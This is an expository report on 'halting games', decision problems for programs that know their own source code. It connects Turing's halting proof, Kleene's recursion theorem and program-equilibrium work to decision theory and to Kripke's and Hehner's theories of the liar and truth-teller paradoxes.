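# Halting games about oneself: how an agent should act when it knows its own source code

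## How a program can be given its own code and a goal about itself

A self-referential halting game is a decision problem for a computer program, called the agent. The agent receives its own source code and a description of the game as input. The description sets out payments that depend on whether this run of the agent eventually halts or goes on forever. The agent's code already determines which happens, yet some agents collect more than others. The game raises questions in decision theory about which way of writing an agent does best and in what sense such an agent chooses anything. It also raises the question of what a program can find out about its own run, which belongs to computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute.

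Halting games about oneself draw on Alan Turing's 1936 work on the limits of computation, a theorem the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938, the game theory of programs that read each other's code, and a decision theory Wei Dai posted online in 2009. No single paper founded the subject, and its name is not established.

### Halting, running on, and Turing's proof

A program is a finite text of instructions that a machine carries out one step at a time. Once started on an input, it either halts, meaning that it stops after finitely many steps, or runs on, meaning that it never stops. For example, a program that only prints one word halts, while a program whose only instruction is to jump back to its own first line runs on. Many programs of interest search for something and halt only if they find it, and it can be hard to tell whether they will halt.

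Turing showed that no program can sort all programs correctly into these two groups. The version of his proof in CS 70's *Self-Reference and Computability* (2026), lecture notes from a Berkeley course, needs only the observation that a program is itself a text, so that one program can serve as input to another, or to itself. Suppose that someone has written a program TestHalt that takes a program P and an input x, always halts, and outputs "yes" if P halts on x and "no" if P runs on. Two more lines then suffice for the following program:

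```
Turing(P):
    if TestHalt(P, P) = "yes" then run on
    else halt
```

Suppose we run Turing with its own text as input. If it halts, it took the second branch, so TestHalt output "no", meaning that Turing runs forever. If it runs forever, it took the first branch, so TestHalt output "yes", meaning that Turing halts. Both cases are contradictory, and the two added lines are harmless, so the assumption that TestHalt exists must be false.

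This is an instance of diagonalisation, which defeats a proposed method by building a case from the method itself and reversing its answer. The name comes from a table that lists all programs down the side and again as inputs along the top, with each cell recording whether the program halts on the input. The program Turing does the opposite of what the diagonal records, so it differs from the first program on the first input, from the second program on the second, and so on. It therefore has no row in a table that was supposed to hold every program.

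The theorem rules out a single program that can correctly determine whether any given program halts. Each particular program still either halts or runs forever, and a glance at its code often shows which. An agent in a halting game only has to halt or run forever, and it will do one or the other in any case, so it doesn't have to solve the halting problem.

The halting problem remains undecidable even if no program is fed its own text. CS 70's notes show this with the question of whether a program halts on the input 0. Given any program P and input x, one can write a program that ignores its own input and runs P on x. A tester for the input 0, applied to that program, would determine whether P halts on x, and Turing proved that no program can do this for every P and x. Banning self-input also wouldn't keep a program from its own text, because a program can produce that text without being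 given it.

### How a program gets hold of its own code

A program can get access to its own code by containing instructions for building it. The program can't simply contain a full copy of its code, because a text that held a complete copy of itself plus anything else would be longer than itself.

CS 70 explains the trick with instructions in plain English. The first attempt is an instruction to print the following sentence, followed by the same instruction in quotation marks. Its output is one line, but the program has two. An instruction to print the sentence twice produces two lines but loses the quotation marks. The version that works is "Print out the following sentence twice, the second time in quotes:", followed by the same sentence in quotation marks. Its output matches the program word for word. The sentence serves as both the instruction to follow and the text to copy. Programmers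 call such a program a quine, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, and can write one in any general-purpose programming language.

Printing one's own text is only one use for it. Kleene's recursion theorem covers every other use that an algorithm can make of it. In the form that Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, proves, it runs as follows: for any task A that takes a program text and an ordinary input w, there is a program R that does on input w exactly what A does on R's own text and w. The proof starts with a program-writing program, F. Given the text of any program M, F writes out the following program, without running it:

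```
on input w:
    r := the output of M when M receives its own text
    carry out A on r and w
```

Now feed F its own text. F writes out the same lines with F in the place of M, and the result is R:

```
on input w:
    r := the output of F when F receives its own text
    carry out A on r and w
```

R is the output of F on F's own text. When R runs, its first step therefore sets r to R's own text, and its second step runs A on that text. Nothing here is infinite, because R contains the texts of F and A, which are both finite, and F always halts, since it only writes text. Fenner cautions that R computes its own description during the first part of its run rather than starting with it.

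The theorem also shortens Turing's proof. Take any candidate tester D, and write a program that obtains its own text, runs D on it, and then does the reverse of what D predicted. D is wrong about that program. (Fenner's version concerns whether a machine accepts its input, but the argument for halting is the same.)

*Machine Self-Reference*, a web page by the University of Delaware computer scientist John Case, illustrates self-reference with a robot that has a transparent front and stands before a mirror and an expandable board. The robot sees its entire mechanism in the mirror and copies it onto the board, correcting for the mirror's reversal. Because the copy is outside the robot, the robot need not contain a smaller robot that contains a smaller one still. Case notes that a program without a mirror can build its self-copy by a mechanism logically similar to the one by which single-celled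 organisms reproduce. The robot's builder can choose any algorithm for using the copy. In a halting game, that algorithm determines whether the agent halts or keeps running.

An agent can have a complete copy of its code without knowing what the code does, as two of Fenner's exercises show. The first is a program that only runs itself on the same input. It never halts, because each run starts another. The second program runs itself on the empty input, then rejects if that inner run accepted and accepts if it rejected. It also runs forever and never reaches the reversal, so no contradiction arises, despite its resemblance to the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). Fenner leaves the proof to the reader, but it can be done by counting steps. Suppose the program halted on the empty input after t steps. It would first have to carry out the inner run step by step. The inner run is the same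 program on the same input, so it would also take t steps. Reversing the result would then bring the total to more than t steps, which is impossible.

### The game and its four goals

In these games, an agent is any program that takes its own code and a game description as input, and then either halts or runs forever. Supplying the code is a convenience, since by the recursion theorem an agent could compute its own code. An agent need not use either input. A constant agent ignores both, and either halts in every game or runs forever in every game.

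The game description names a second program, the companion program, along with the input on which the companion runs. It then lists what the agent receives for each of the four combinations of behaviour. Four goals matter most:

| Goal | Winning behaviour if the companion halts | Winning behaviour if the companion runs on |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | halt | halt |
| Run on | run on | run on |
| Matching game | halt | run on |
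| Opposite game | run on | halt |

In the first two games, the companion's behaviour does not affect whether the agent wins. In a matching game the agent wins by halting exactly when the companion halts, and in an opposite game by halting exactly when the companion does not. These four are the only goals under which exactly one behaviour of the agent wins for each behaviour of the companion, because there are two choices for the winning behaviour when the companion halts and two when it does not.

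The payoffs are values that the rules assign to outcomes. No program can compute them in every case. If an agent's goal is to halt, its payoff depends on whether it halts, and Turing proved that no program can determine this for every agent. So "the agent receives 1 for running on" means that this outcome has the value 1, even though there is never a time at which the payoff could be delivered.

Even when the companion is unrelated to the agent, the matching game is easier than the opposite game. (The argument in this paragraph is an original derivation.) One agent wins the matching game against every such companion. It reads the companion's code in the game description, runs that code step by step, and halts if and when the companion halts. No agent wins the opposite game against every companion. If one did, we could test whether any program halts by naming that program as the companion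 and running it alongside the agent, one step of each in turn. Exactly one of the two would halt, and by seeing which one, we would learn whether the program halts. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Against any single companion, either the agent that always halts or the agent that never halts wins, but it is hard to know which.

A companion can also be closely connected to the agent. Fenner proves a double recursion theorem, which recasts a result by the logician Raymond Smullyan. For any two tasks, there are two programs, one for each task, that each have access to both programs' code. An agent and its companion can thus each work on the other's code as well as their own. In the extreme case, the companion is not a separate program.

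### When the companion is the agent's own run

In one matching game, the agent receives 10 if both programs halt, 1 if neither does, and 0 if only one does.

| | Companion halts | Companion runs on |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent halts** | 10 | 0 |
| **Agent runs on** | 0 | 1 |

With a separate companion, all four cells are possible, and the agent's best behaviour depends on what the companion does. If the game description names the agent's own run as the companion, the two cells worth 0 are impossible, because a single run cannot both halt and run on. The agent then receives 10 for halting and 1 for running on, so the constant agent that always halts receives the maximum. (The reductions for this game and its opposite are again original derivations.)

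This answer depends on the payments. The goal of halting exactly when the companion halts does not favour either behaviour, because every run matches itself. An agent with only that goal has met it before the first step and has no reason to halt, but an agent written to collect the larger sum has one.

The reduction also holds if the companion is a second run of the agent on another machine, with the same code and the same game description, because a program free of random or outside influences does the same thing whenever it starts on the same input. If the companion instead runs the agent's code with a different game description, the code may halt in one game and run forever in the other, so the cells worth 0 become possible again.

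In the opposite game, the agent receives 10 if exactly one of the two programs halts, and 0 otherwise. When the companion is the agent's own run, either both halt or neither does, so the agent receives 0 whatever its code. The game is still consistent, because every agent either halts or runs forever, and the rules assign a payment to each case. Turing's proof ends in a contradiction because it assumes a program that is always right about whether programs halt, whereas this game only gives the agent a goal, which can be impossible to achieve.

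Each of the four goals has a rule f, listed in the table of goals, that gives the winning behaviour for each behaviour of the companion. When the companion is the agent's own run, the agent wins exactly when its behaviour b satisfies b = f(b). This equation has one solution for the goal of halting, one for the goal of running on, two for the matching game, and none for the opposite game.

In *Epimenides, Gödel, Turing* (2020), Eric Hehner, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, defines two procedures with the same structure. The first, *straight*, halts if a halting tester outputs that it halts and otherwise runs forever, so either answer about it would be correct. The second, *twist*, does the reverse, so either answer would be wrong. Hehner concludes that the specification of a halting tester is inconsistent in the same way as the liar paradox. Most computer scientists think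 the specification makes sense but no program can meet it, and Hehner acknowledges that almost everyone disagrees with him.

The majority seems right, and the opposite game helps show why. The behaviour of *twist* is unsettled only while the tester inside it is just a description. Once any actual program takes the tester's place, *twist* becomes an ordinary program that either halts or runs forever. The tester then answers wrongly or never answers, and in either case there is a correct answer that it fails to give. An agent in the opposite game likewise has a definite behaviour and a definite payment, which is 0.

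### Goals about one program and goals about whoever is playing

A game description can specify its companion in two ways. It can quote the code of a particular program, K, so that the goal in an opposite game is to halt exactly when K does not. Or it can refer to whoever is playing, so that the goal is to halt exactly when you yourself do not. The first kind of goal is fixed, because the companion is K whoever plays, while the second is player-relative, because the companion changes with the player.

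Which agents lose an opposite game depends on how the game specifies the companion. Suppose a fixed opposite game names agent K's run in that same game as the companion. K is certain to lose, but the game is winnable for any other agent, because K is then a separate companion. For instance, if K always halts, the constant agent that always runs on gets the full 10. In the player-relative version, where the companion is the player's own run, every agent loses, including that one.

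Hehner's question "Can Carol correctly answer 'no' to this question?" works like the fixed version. If Carol answers "no", she denies that her answer is correct. If she answers "yes", she says that "no" is the correct answer. Dave can answer "no" to the same question and be right, since Carol cannot correctly answer "no". If "anyone" replaces "Carol", nobody eligible to answer can do so correctly. Hehner calls a specification objective if the behaviour it requires is the same whoever performs it, and subjective if that behaviour varies with the performer. The Carol question is subjective by this test, although it refers to one fixed person. His terms therefore do not correspond to "fixed" and "player-relative", because a fixed goal can be subjective whenever the program it names is also a possible player.

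Player-relative goals also behave oddly when someone copies or translates the player. In another of Hehner's examples, a program must answer whether it is itself a Pascal program. A Python program can answer correctly by simply printing "no", or by getting its own text, analysing it, and printing "no" based on the analysis. If someone translates both programs into Pascal, the first still prints "no", which is now wrong, while the second prints "yes", which is right. No translation of either program into Pascal could preserve both its behaviour and its success, because the correct answer changes from "no" to "yes".

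The same problem arises in halting games. Suppose an agent for the 10/1/0 game has the rule "halt if the companion's code is identical to the following text", followed by the agent's own code, which is inserted using a quine. A second agent compares the companion's code with its own first input. Both recognise their own code. Then someone edits a comment in each file, which changes only the text. If the inserted material in the first agent still reproduces the old text, that agent no longer recognises itself and follows whatever rule it has for companions with different code. The second agent is unaffected. Fenner's notes contain a simple example of self-recognition, a machine that accepts its own description and rejects every other text.

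The distinction between player-relative and fixed games matters when comparing agents by their earnings. In a player-relative game, each agent's companion is itself, so two agents with different totals have played with different companions. A fixed game gives every agent the same companion, but it treats the agent it names differently from the others, and a designer can use this to build a game against that agent.

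### Where the set-up comes from

Games between programs that read source code are older than the halting version. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces the use of self-reproducing programs in this field to work by McAfee in 1984 and by Rubinstein in 1998. In Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 model, two players each submit a program that can read both programs' code. Tennenholtz allowed only programs without loops, so every program halts.

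Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, lifted that restriction and let the players submit any program. A program that outputs an action after t steps earns its player the ordinary payoff of the game multiplied by δ to the power t, where δ is slightly below 1, so longer computations earn less. A program that never outputs an action earns 0, and an opponent that does output one then receives the best payoff available for its action. Halting therefore affects the payoffs, but running forever is never better than halting because payoffs in Fortnow's games are never negative. He ends by asking whether Kleene's recursion theorem could remove the need to give each program its own code. According to the 2022 note, it can for the Prisoner's Dilemma without time discounting, where programs that reproduce their own source yield all the same results. Under Fortnow's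 rule, this substitution would presumably lower payoffs slightly, because a program uses steps to compute its own text.

The closest earlier description of a game about halting is *Game Theory vs The Halting Problem* (2016), a blog post whose author looked for literature on the idea and found none. It recasts Turing's proof as a contest between two players, G and H. G either halts or runs forever, and H predicts which by answering "yes" or "no". H wins if the prediction is correct, and G wins otherwise. There is no equilibrium when both players' behaviour is fixed, because one of them can always gain by switching. If both toss fair coins, each wins half the time and neither can improve on that. In the terms of halting games, H has a matching goal and G has an opposite goal, but they are separate players, and neither plays against its own run.

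The post's author also wondered whether randomness might make the halting problem solvable, and in the comments proposed a standard for a program H with access to random bits. H must halt with probability 1 and, for any program G, answer "yes" with the same probability that G halts. An original derivation shows that no program can meet this standard. If G uses no randomness, it halts with probability 1 or 0, so H would have to answer correctly with probability 1. An ordinary program could then simulate H on its possible random bits and add up the probability of each answer until one total passed one half. This would decide halting for every non-random program, which is impossible.

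*AI cooperation in practice* contains a puzzle by Vladimir Slepnev about a program that returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1. The puzzle resembles the matching game but uses return values instead of halting. No earlier text is known to contain the one-player 10/1/0 game.

The idea of an agent facing the consequences of its own code comes mostly from Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that has its own source code S and an input X, and must produce an output Y. Telling the algorithm to "run S" doesn't help, because the question is what S should be in the first place. Dai proposes comparing outputs by their consequences for other programs. Any program that calls S on X as a subroutine receives Y. If S returns something else, programs that call a different subroutine S′, whose output always equals that of S, also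 run differently, even if the two codes look nothing alike.

The agent in Dai's scheme has preferences about how certain programs P1, P2 and so on run. For each possible output Y, it forms a probability distribution over the execution histories E1, E2 and so on of those programs. It then outputs the Y with the highest expected utility, the sum of P_Y(E1, E2, …) × U(E1, E2, …) over all the histories. Dai leaves open where the probabilities come from, assigning the job to an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine". The proposal later became known as updateless decision theory. Applied to the matching game, it treats the payment rule as another place where the agent's code occurs, and the code occurs there twice, once as player and once as companion. S does the same thing in both places, so the problem again reduces to two numbers.

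Vladimir Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, asks how an agent can control anything in a world that is a program with no parameters. The program's output follows from its code, which includes the agent's code. His example is Newcomb's problem, which he takes from Slepnev, whose agent searches for proofs about its own actions. A reliable predictor has put 1,000,000 into a closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An open box holds 1,000. The world program uses the agent's decision twice, once to set the contents of the closed box and once to pay out.

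Treat the two consultations as independent, and the problem has four outcomes:

| | Predicted: closed box only | Predicted: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes closed box only** | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| **Takes both boxes** | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Since the two consultations always agree, the only possible payoffs are 1,000,000 and 1,000. The matching game has the same form, but its impossible cells are less tempting because they are worth 0, whereas one impossible cell in Newcomb's problem holds the largest payoff.

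Nesov advises leaving the outcome's dependence on the agent out of the problem statement and having the agent reconstruct it from the two codes. In one of his variants, the predictor is a separate program that computes the same decision as the agent by other means, and the world receives the agent's action as an explicit parameter. A reader of this notation could think that the action affects only the payout, but the content of the box depends on it just as much. A halting game can mislead in the same way if it lists the companion's code without mentioning that it is also the agent's code. On control, Nesov argues that the agent usually cannot work out the world's output in advance but can establish conditional statements about it. In the matching game these would be "if this agent halts, the payment is 10" and "if this agent runs on, the payment is 1". An agent written to act on such a pair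 halts. The second statement is then true simply because its condition is false.

In both authors' examples, the agent returns an output and the world program continues from there. But if an agent never halts, any program that calls it and waits for the result never halts either, so a world program of this kind could never reach the payment of 1. The payment rule of a halting game therefore has to be a mathematical function that no program computes in general. Dai allowed for this when he noted in passing that his scheme extends to uncomputable universes.

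## What theories of paradox settle about these games and what they leave open

When the agent is its own companion, two behaviours meet the goal of the matching game and none meets the goal of the opposite game. The same two patterns occur in sentences about their own truth, and logicians have several theories of such sentences. A theory that settles how to treat these sentences might also settle how to play the games.

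### The liar and the truth-teller

The liar sentence is "This sentence is false." If it is true then it is false, and if it is false then it is true. The truth-teller, "This sentence is true", can consistently be either true or false. Hehner writes the liar as the equation L = (L = false), which he calls overdetermined because it has no solution. He writes the truth-teller as U = (U = true), which he calls underdetermined because it has two. Replacing "true" with "halts" and "false" with "doesn't halt" turns these into the equations of the opposite game and the matching game, respectively.

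Self-reference alone doesn't cause paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the truth-teller refers to itself without being paradoxical. In *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, the philosopher Saul Kripke (1975) gives the name "Jack" to the sentence "Jack is short", which is then meaningful and true. The liar also contains a reversal. In *Self-referential basis of undecidable dynamics*, Prokopenko, Harré and colleagues (2017) list the ability to implement negation as one of three sources of undecidability, along with the use of programs as data and access to unlimited memory. They quote the physicist Charles Bennett, who observed that if a universal computer could solve its own halting problem, someone could program it to contradict itself, "halting only if it foresaw that it would fail to halt", which is the goal of the opposite game.

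Reversals can also be spread over several players. Hehner's two-sentence liar consists of "The next sentence is true" and "The previous sentence is false". Neither is paradoxical alone, but together they have no consistent truth values. The same can happen with agents in a ring, where each agent's companion is the next agent's run. (This extension is an original derivation.) Around the ring, each opposite goal reverses the required behaviour and each matching goal preserves it. The agents can therefore all win only if the number of opposite goals is even, and then there are two ways to do so. For example, two agents that play the opposite game against each other both win if one halts and the other runs on. They need different code or different inputs to do this, since two identical runs would do the same thing and both lose.

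Turing's 1936 proof did not use a reversal. His machines print endless sequences of binary digits, and he called a machine circular if it gets stuck after finitely many. He supposed that a tester for circularity existed and used it to build a machine H, which goes through the list of all machines, skips the circular ones, and prints the first digit of the first remaining machine's sequence, the second digit of the second's, and so on. With a working tester, H should never get stuck. But H is on the list too, and when it reaches its own entry, it has to compute its own output up to the digit it is about to print, so it gets stuck. Floyd (2012), in *Turing and Wittgenstein*, describes the instruction that H reaches as "do what you do" and contrasts H with a "Contrary" machine, which has negation built in.

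According to Floyd, Ludwig Wittgenstein reworked this argument in 1947 as a point about rules. His version has a list of rules for writing out decimals, and a diagonal rule that copies its nth digit from the nth rule. If the diagonal rule were itself number 100 on the list, its instruction for the hundredth digit would be to write whatever it writes there. Wittgenstein concluded that it is not a rule for this digit. Floyd stresses that nobody can follow this instruction, because it is tautologous, and that the argument needs no contradiction.

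The matching goal stops being useful as an instruction in the same way. "Halt exactly when your companion halts" can guide an agent if the companion is another program. If the companion is the agent's own run, the instruction amounts to "do what you are doing", which can't guide an agent because every agent already satisfies it. An agent that tries to follow it by waiting to see what it does is in the position of Turing's H.

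These games differ from the liar and the truth-teller in two ways. First, a sentence is true exactly when things are as it describes, so the liar's truth value would have to satisfy L = (L = false), and the lack of a solution is a problem for logic. The equation b = f(b) only states when an agent wins, and an agent whose behaviour violates it loses. Second, someone who considers the truth-teller has to judge a sentence that nothing else makes true or false, and the judgement doesn't make it true either, whereas an agent makes "this run halts" true by halting.

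The liar sentence explains why the opposite game is unwinnable, and the truth-teller sentence explains why the matching goal alone favours neither behaviour. Neither sentence has anything corresponding to the payments of 10 and 1, which are the only reason to prefer halting.

### Levels of language and bans on self-reference

The logician Alfred Tarski proved that a classical language, in which every predicate is either true or false of each thing, cannot contain a truth predicate for all its own sentences. A richer language can contain one for the first language, a still richer language can contain one for the second, and so on. In this hierarchy, a sentence can only call sentences on lower levels true or false, so nobody can formulate the liar sentence.

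Kripke objects to philosophers who read this as a prohibition on self-reference. He sees only theorems about what a classical language can express. Kurt Gödel had already shown how to construct sentences of arithmetic that refer to themselves, and Kripke calls a general ban on self-referential sentences hopeless.

The halting games do not conflict with Tarski's theorem either, because their goals can be stated without a truth predicate. "This program halts" is a statement of arithmetic, meaning that there is a number of steps after which the program has stopped. When the agent is its own companion, the matching goal is that the run halts exactly when it halts, which is trivially true, and the opposite goal is that the run halts exactly when it does not, which is trivially false. Both statements have ordinary truth values, so neither needs a hierarchy of languages.

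A technical remark by Kripke explains why the two games differ. A Σ1 statement is a claim that some number has a property that a program can check in finite time. "Program P halts" is the standard example. The claim that a Σ1 statement is true is itself Σ1, since a program can run P and halt if P does. Kripke notes that this is enough to construct truth-tellers without leaving the hierarchy. Fenner's program that only runs itself on the same input is one example. It halts if and only if it halts, and in fact it runs forever. No liar arises in the same way, because "P runs forever" is not in general a Σ1 statement, and no program can halt for exactly those P that run forever.

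Strict levels would also exclude some games whose outcomes are settled. Kripke imagines that Nixon and his former counsel Dean each call everything the other has said about Watergate false. If a statement can only concern lower levels, at least one of their claims cannot cover the other. Yet if Dean has said one true thing about Watergate, Nixon's claim is false, and we can then assess Dean's. Two agents can likewise be each other's companions. If the first halts at once and the second watches the first and halts when it does, both behaviours are settled, even though each agent's payment depends on the other.

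One also can't identify the troublesome cases from their wording. In another of Kripke's examples, Jones says that most of Nixon's claims about Watergate are false. This is an ordinary assertion, but it becomes paradoxical if one of Nixon's claims is that everything Jones says about Watergate is true and the rest are evenly split between true and false. Similarly, suppose the description of an opposite game specifies the companion as whatever program is running on machine 7. Some agent can win the game if another program is running there, but no agent can win if the player is running there, even though the description is the same in both cases.

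A type restriction is a rule of a programming language that rejects certain combinations before a program runs, such as adding a number to a word. A rule against giving an agent its own code would do little to prevent self-referential games, because the agent can compute that code anyway, by the recursion theorem. A rule against companions whose text is identical to the agent's would catch exact copies, but editing a comment is enough to evade it. A rule against all companions that behave like the agent cannot be enforced, by the following argument, which is original to this report. Suppose the agent always halts, and let the companion be the program "run P, then halt". The companion behaves like the agent exactly when P halts, so a checker that could always recognise such companions would solve the halting problem.

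A language without loops would have more effect, because every program in it halts. But that would rule out running forever, which is one of the two possible behaviours in a halting game.

An informal proposal posted online in 2026 puts the restriction on a run's use of predictions. It distinguishes a program's code, its current run, a halting predictor, and the predictor's result, which it doesn't treat as ordinary data. A prediction about a run creates a link from that run to the result. Using the result to choose the next step creates a link from the result to the current run. If the links form a loop, so that a run acts on a prediction about itself, the program contains a type error. The program in the usual proof of Turing's theorem contains such a loop when it receives its own text.

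The proposal does not claim to remove undecidability. It includes the example of a program that runs some program e on e's own text and halts if that run halts. The rule permits this program because it uses no predictor, but deciding, for every e, whether the program halts would solve the halting problem.

The proposal doesn't help much with halting games. (This test of it is original too.) A constant agent passes because it uses no predictions. An agent that obtains its own text through the recursion theorem and analyses it with ordinary code also passes, because it never calls anything labelled as a halting predictor. Extending the rule to every computation that amounts to a prediction would require a way to recognise those computations, which again depends on what programs do rather than on how they look. The rule is also too broad for the matching game. It forbids an agent from halting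 because it has predicted that it will halt, even though this agent makes its prediction true and earns 10. Acting on a prediction about oneself only causes a contradiction when the agent reverses the prediction. In the opposite game, the rule can't help because every agent receives 0 with or without it.

### Kripke's fixed points

Kripke's own theory keeps a single truth predicate but leaves it undefined for some sentences. The predicate's interpretation is a pair of sets, S1 for what counts as true and S2 for what counts as false, and the predicate is undefined for everything outside both. Kleene's rules extend this to compound sentences. For instance, "A or B" is true if one part is true, even if the other is undefined.

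Both sets start empty. In the first round, "snow is white" enters S1 because its truth doesn't depend on the word "true". In the second, "'Snow is white' is true" enters S1, and so on. A sentence that has a value keeps it in all later rounds, a property that Kripke calls monotonicity. He shows that the rounds must reach a stage, possibly after infinitely many, at which nothing changes. At this stage, called a fixed point, the sentences that come out true are exactly those already in S1, and those that come out false are already in S2.

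Kripke calls a sentence grounded if it has a value in this smallest fixed point. The truth-teller is not grounded, since it would need a value before it could get one. But if we put it into S1 at the start, it stays there, and the rounds lead to a different fixed point, in which it is true. Starting it in S2 leads to a fixed point in which it is false. Kripke calls a sentence paradoxical if it has no value in any fixed point, and the liar is such a sentence.

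Programs that run other programs are monotonic in a similar way. Suppose that a program can only run its companion and observe whether it halts. It can detect that the companion has halted, but never that the companion will run forever. Such a program has four conceivable rules: always halt, never halt, halt if the companion halts, and halt if it does not. Only the first three are possible. A program with the fourth rule would have to halt after finitely many steps when its companion runs forever. By then it has only detected that the companion hasn't halted yet, so it would also halt when running a companion that behaves identically up to that point and halts later, which breaks the rule.

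Topologists describe this with Sierpinski space, which has two points, here standing for "halts" and "runs on". Nextjournal's *Topology on data types* counts three continuous functions from this space to itself, and nLab, an online mathematics reference, notes that every function on it is monotonic. (Both statements concern functions that the space's structure allows, which exclude the one that swaps the points.)

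Now let each program watch its own run in the 10/1/0 matching game. The results are an original derivation:

| Rule | Self-consistent outcomes | What the program does | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always halt | halt | halts | 10 |
| Never halt | run on | runs on | 1 |
| Halt if the companion halts | halt, run on | runs on | 1 |
| Halt if the companion does not | none | no such program exists | none |

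The third program is a truth-teller, and Kripke's theory describes it well. Both outcomes are consistent with its rule, just as the truth-teller can be true in one fixed point and false in another. A machine that carries out the rule starts from "has not halted", and nothing in the rule ever changes that, which corresponds to the smallest fixed point. The program therefore earns 1, although the other outcome, worth 10, was equally consistent.

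The correspondence fails for running on. Kripke insists that "undefined" is the lack of a truth value, not a third one. Running on, however, is one of the two things an agent can do, and this game pays 1 for it. If the game paid 10 for running on and 1 for halting, the third program would earn the maximum, again without taking the payments into account.

Kripke's theory could guide an agent only if it gave a reason to prefer one of the fixed points, and Kripke doesn't firmly recommend one. He considers the smallest probably the most natural model of the ordinary concept of truth, but it would leave the third program with only 1. He also singles out the largest fixed point that involves no arbitrary choices, which leaves the truth-teller without a value because the concept of truth gives no reason to call it true rather than false. In the matching game, one outcome pays more, so the agent's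 choice isn't arbitrary, even though the corresponding choice in a theory of truth would be.

The result about watching also has limited scope, because agents in these games can read code. An agent may recognise an obvious endless loop in a separate companion and halt, which wins the opposite game against that companion, but no agent can do this for every companion. In the matching game, reading code may let an agent reach the outcome worth 10 without being a constant agent, for example through Löb's theorem, which concerns statements whose truth follows from their provability.

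Revision theory, another approach to circular definitions, replaces the undefined starting point with a guess and repeatedly applies the definition to it. In the matching game, "halt" leads to "halt" and "run on" leads to "run on", so both guesses are stable. In the opposite game, each guess leads to the other, so they alternate forever. *An Application of Circular Definitions* (Chapuis, 2003) applies circular definitions to rational decision. It argues that revision avoids a problem with solutions that restrict the usual idealisations, but does not claim that only revision avoids it. For halting games, revision theory gives much the same result as the fixed points, since it distinguishes the two games but does not select between the stable guesses, a choice that depends on the payments.

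### Hehner's specifications that depend on the performer

The theories so far assume that there is a definite fact about whether a program halts. Hehner doubts that the usual specification of a halting tester makes sense. He writes on his web page *the Halting Problem* that he first thought the specification of the halting function itself was inconsistent. In later papers, he finds an inconsistency only in asking for a program that decides halting for all programs in the language it is written in, so a program in a different language might succeed. Stoddart (2019) defends Hehner's dissent from the textbook account in *The Halting Paradox*.

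Huizing, Kuiper and Verhoeff reply to Hehner in *Halting Still Standing* (2010). They find that his argument tacitly assumes that the equation defining his contradictory specification has a solution. Without a solution, the equation defines nothing, and the contradiction does not count against the concept of halting. They add that this gap does not affect the standard proof about programs. In the opposite game, likewise, the equation has no solution, so no agent wins, but every agent still either halts or runs forever.

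Hehner's later position rests on a distinction between objective specifications and subjective ones, which depend on who or what carries them out. *Objective and Subjective Specifications* (Hehner, 2018) presents two views of the request to decide halting for all programs in a language L. The accepted view is that the request is objective and no program in any language can fulfil it. The alternative view is that the request is subjective, and that a program in another language M can fulfil it but a translation of that program into L cannot. For instance, the M program might correctly output that the reversing program *twist* halts, while its translation wrongly outputs that *twist* never halts. Hehner prefers the alternative for what he calls the "weak reason" that he sees no inconsistency in it.

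The strongest case against it appears in one of his own papers. Hehner (2016), in *Diagonalize Then Reduce*, reports an argument that a friend put to him. Let D be a function that, for every L program p, differs from p's output on p's own text. Suppose that an M program C computes D. Translate C into an L program B with the same outputs. Then:

C(B) = D(B) ≠ B(B) = C(B)

The first step holds because C computes D, the second by the definition of D, and the third because B and C have the same outputs. This is a contradiction, so no M program computes D. A program that decided halting for L would make it possible to compute D, so no M program decides halting for L either.

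Hehner replies that "equivalent program" can mean either a program with the same outputs or a program that satisfies the same specification. His example is the question "Can an L program correctly answer 'no' to this question?" An M program can correctly print "no", but its translation into L is wrong when it prints "no", because an L program is now answering.

The example is sound, but it doesn't carry over to halting, because whether its answer "no" is correct depends on who gives it. Hehner grants in the same paper that the function D and the halting function are consistently defined and not self-referential. Each assigns one answer to each text, regardless of who computes it. A program in any language that outputs the right answer for every text computes the function, and so does any translation with the same outputs.

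Hehner also applies the argument to computers in different places instead of different languages. He imagines two identical, unconnected computers, C and D, where a tester on D might decide halting for all programs on C but fail when moved to C. This can't happen with ordinary programs. Suppose a program *twist* on C runs C's copy of the tester on its own text, then does the opposite of what the tester predicts. The copy on D, given the same text, outputs the same prediction, so it is also wrong about *twist*. The outputs could differ only if the tester had some information about which computer it was on. That location alone doesn't change what a program does also supports the payoff reduction when the companion is a second run of the agent on another machine. Otherwise, one run might halt while the other ran on, and payments of 0 in the matching game would be possible again.

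The part of Hehner's position that remains concerns the relation between the tester and the programs it tests. Bergstra and Middelburg (2009), in *Autosolvability of Halting Problem Instances for Instruction Sequences*, also present Turing's result as one about programs. Requiring a program of a certain kind to solve the halting problem for all programs of that kind leads to a contradiction. An imagined device outside that kind, such as a halting oracle that always reports correctly whether an ordinary program halts, avoids this contradiction. But a Python program that tests Pascal programs is not outside the kind, because each language can compute whatever the other can.

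His distinction is still useful for describing goals. One of his specifications is "Lift Bob", which Hercules can carry out but Bob cannot, however strong Bob is. Similarly, other agents can win a fixed opposite game, but the agent K that it names loses however well it reasons, and any change to K's behaviour would produce a different program. The player-relative opposite game is closer to his question about whether anyone can correctly answer "no", since no participant can succeed. However, a player of that game can know everything relevant about its position and still have no winning move. It can print "I will receive 0" and be right, because the game scores whether it halts, not what it prints.

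### The games as ordinary payoff tables

These results suggest that halting games need no new theory. Once we strike out the impossible cells, the matching game yields 10 if the agent halts and 1 if it doesn't, so the programmer should write an agent that halts. The opposite game yields 0 either way, so it doesn't matter which agent the programmer writes. Decision theory can handle both choices, and neither involves a liar sentence.

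The view accounts for every payment in both games and explains why the opposite game is consistent. It also gives correct advice to a programmer who knows that the agent and the companion are the same. None of the theories of paradox improves on that advice, and some cannot represent the payments.

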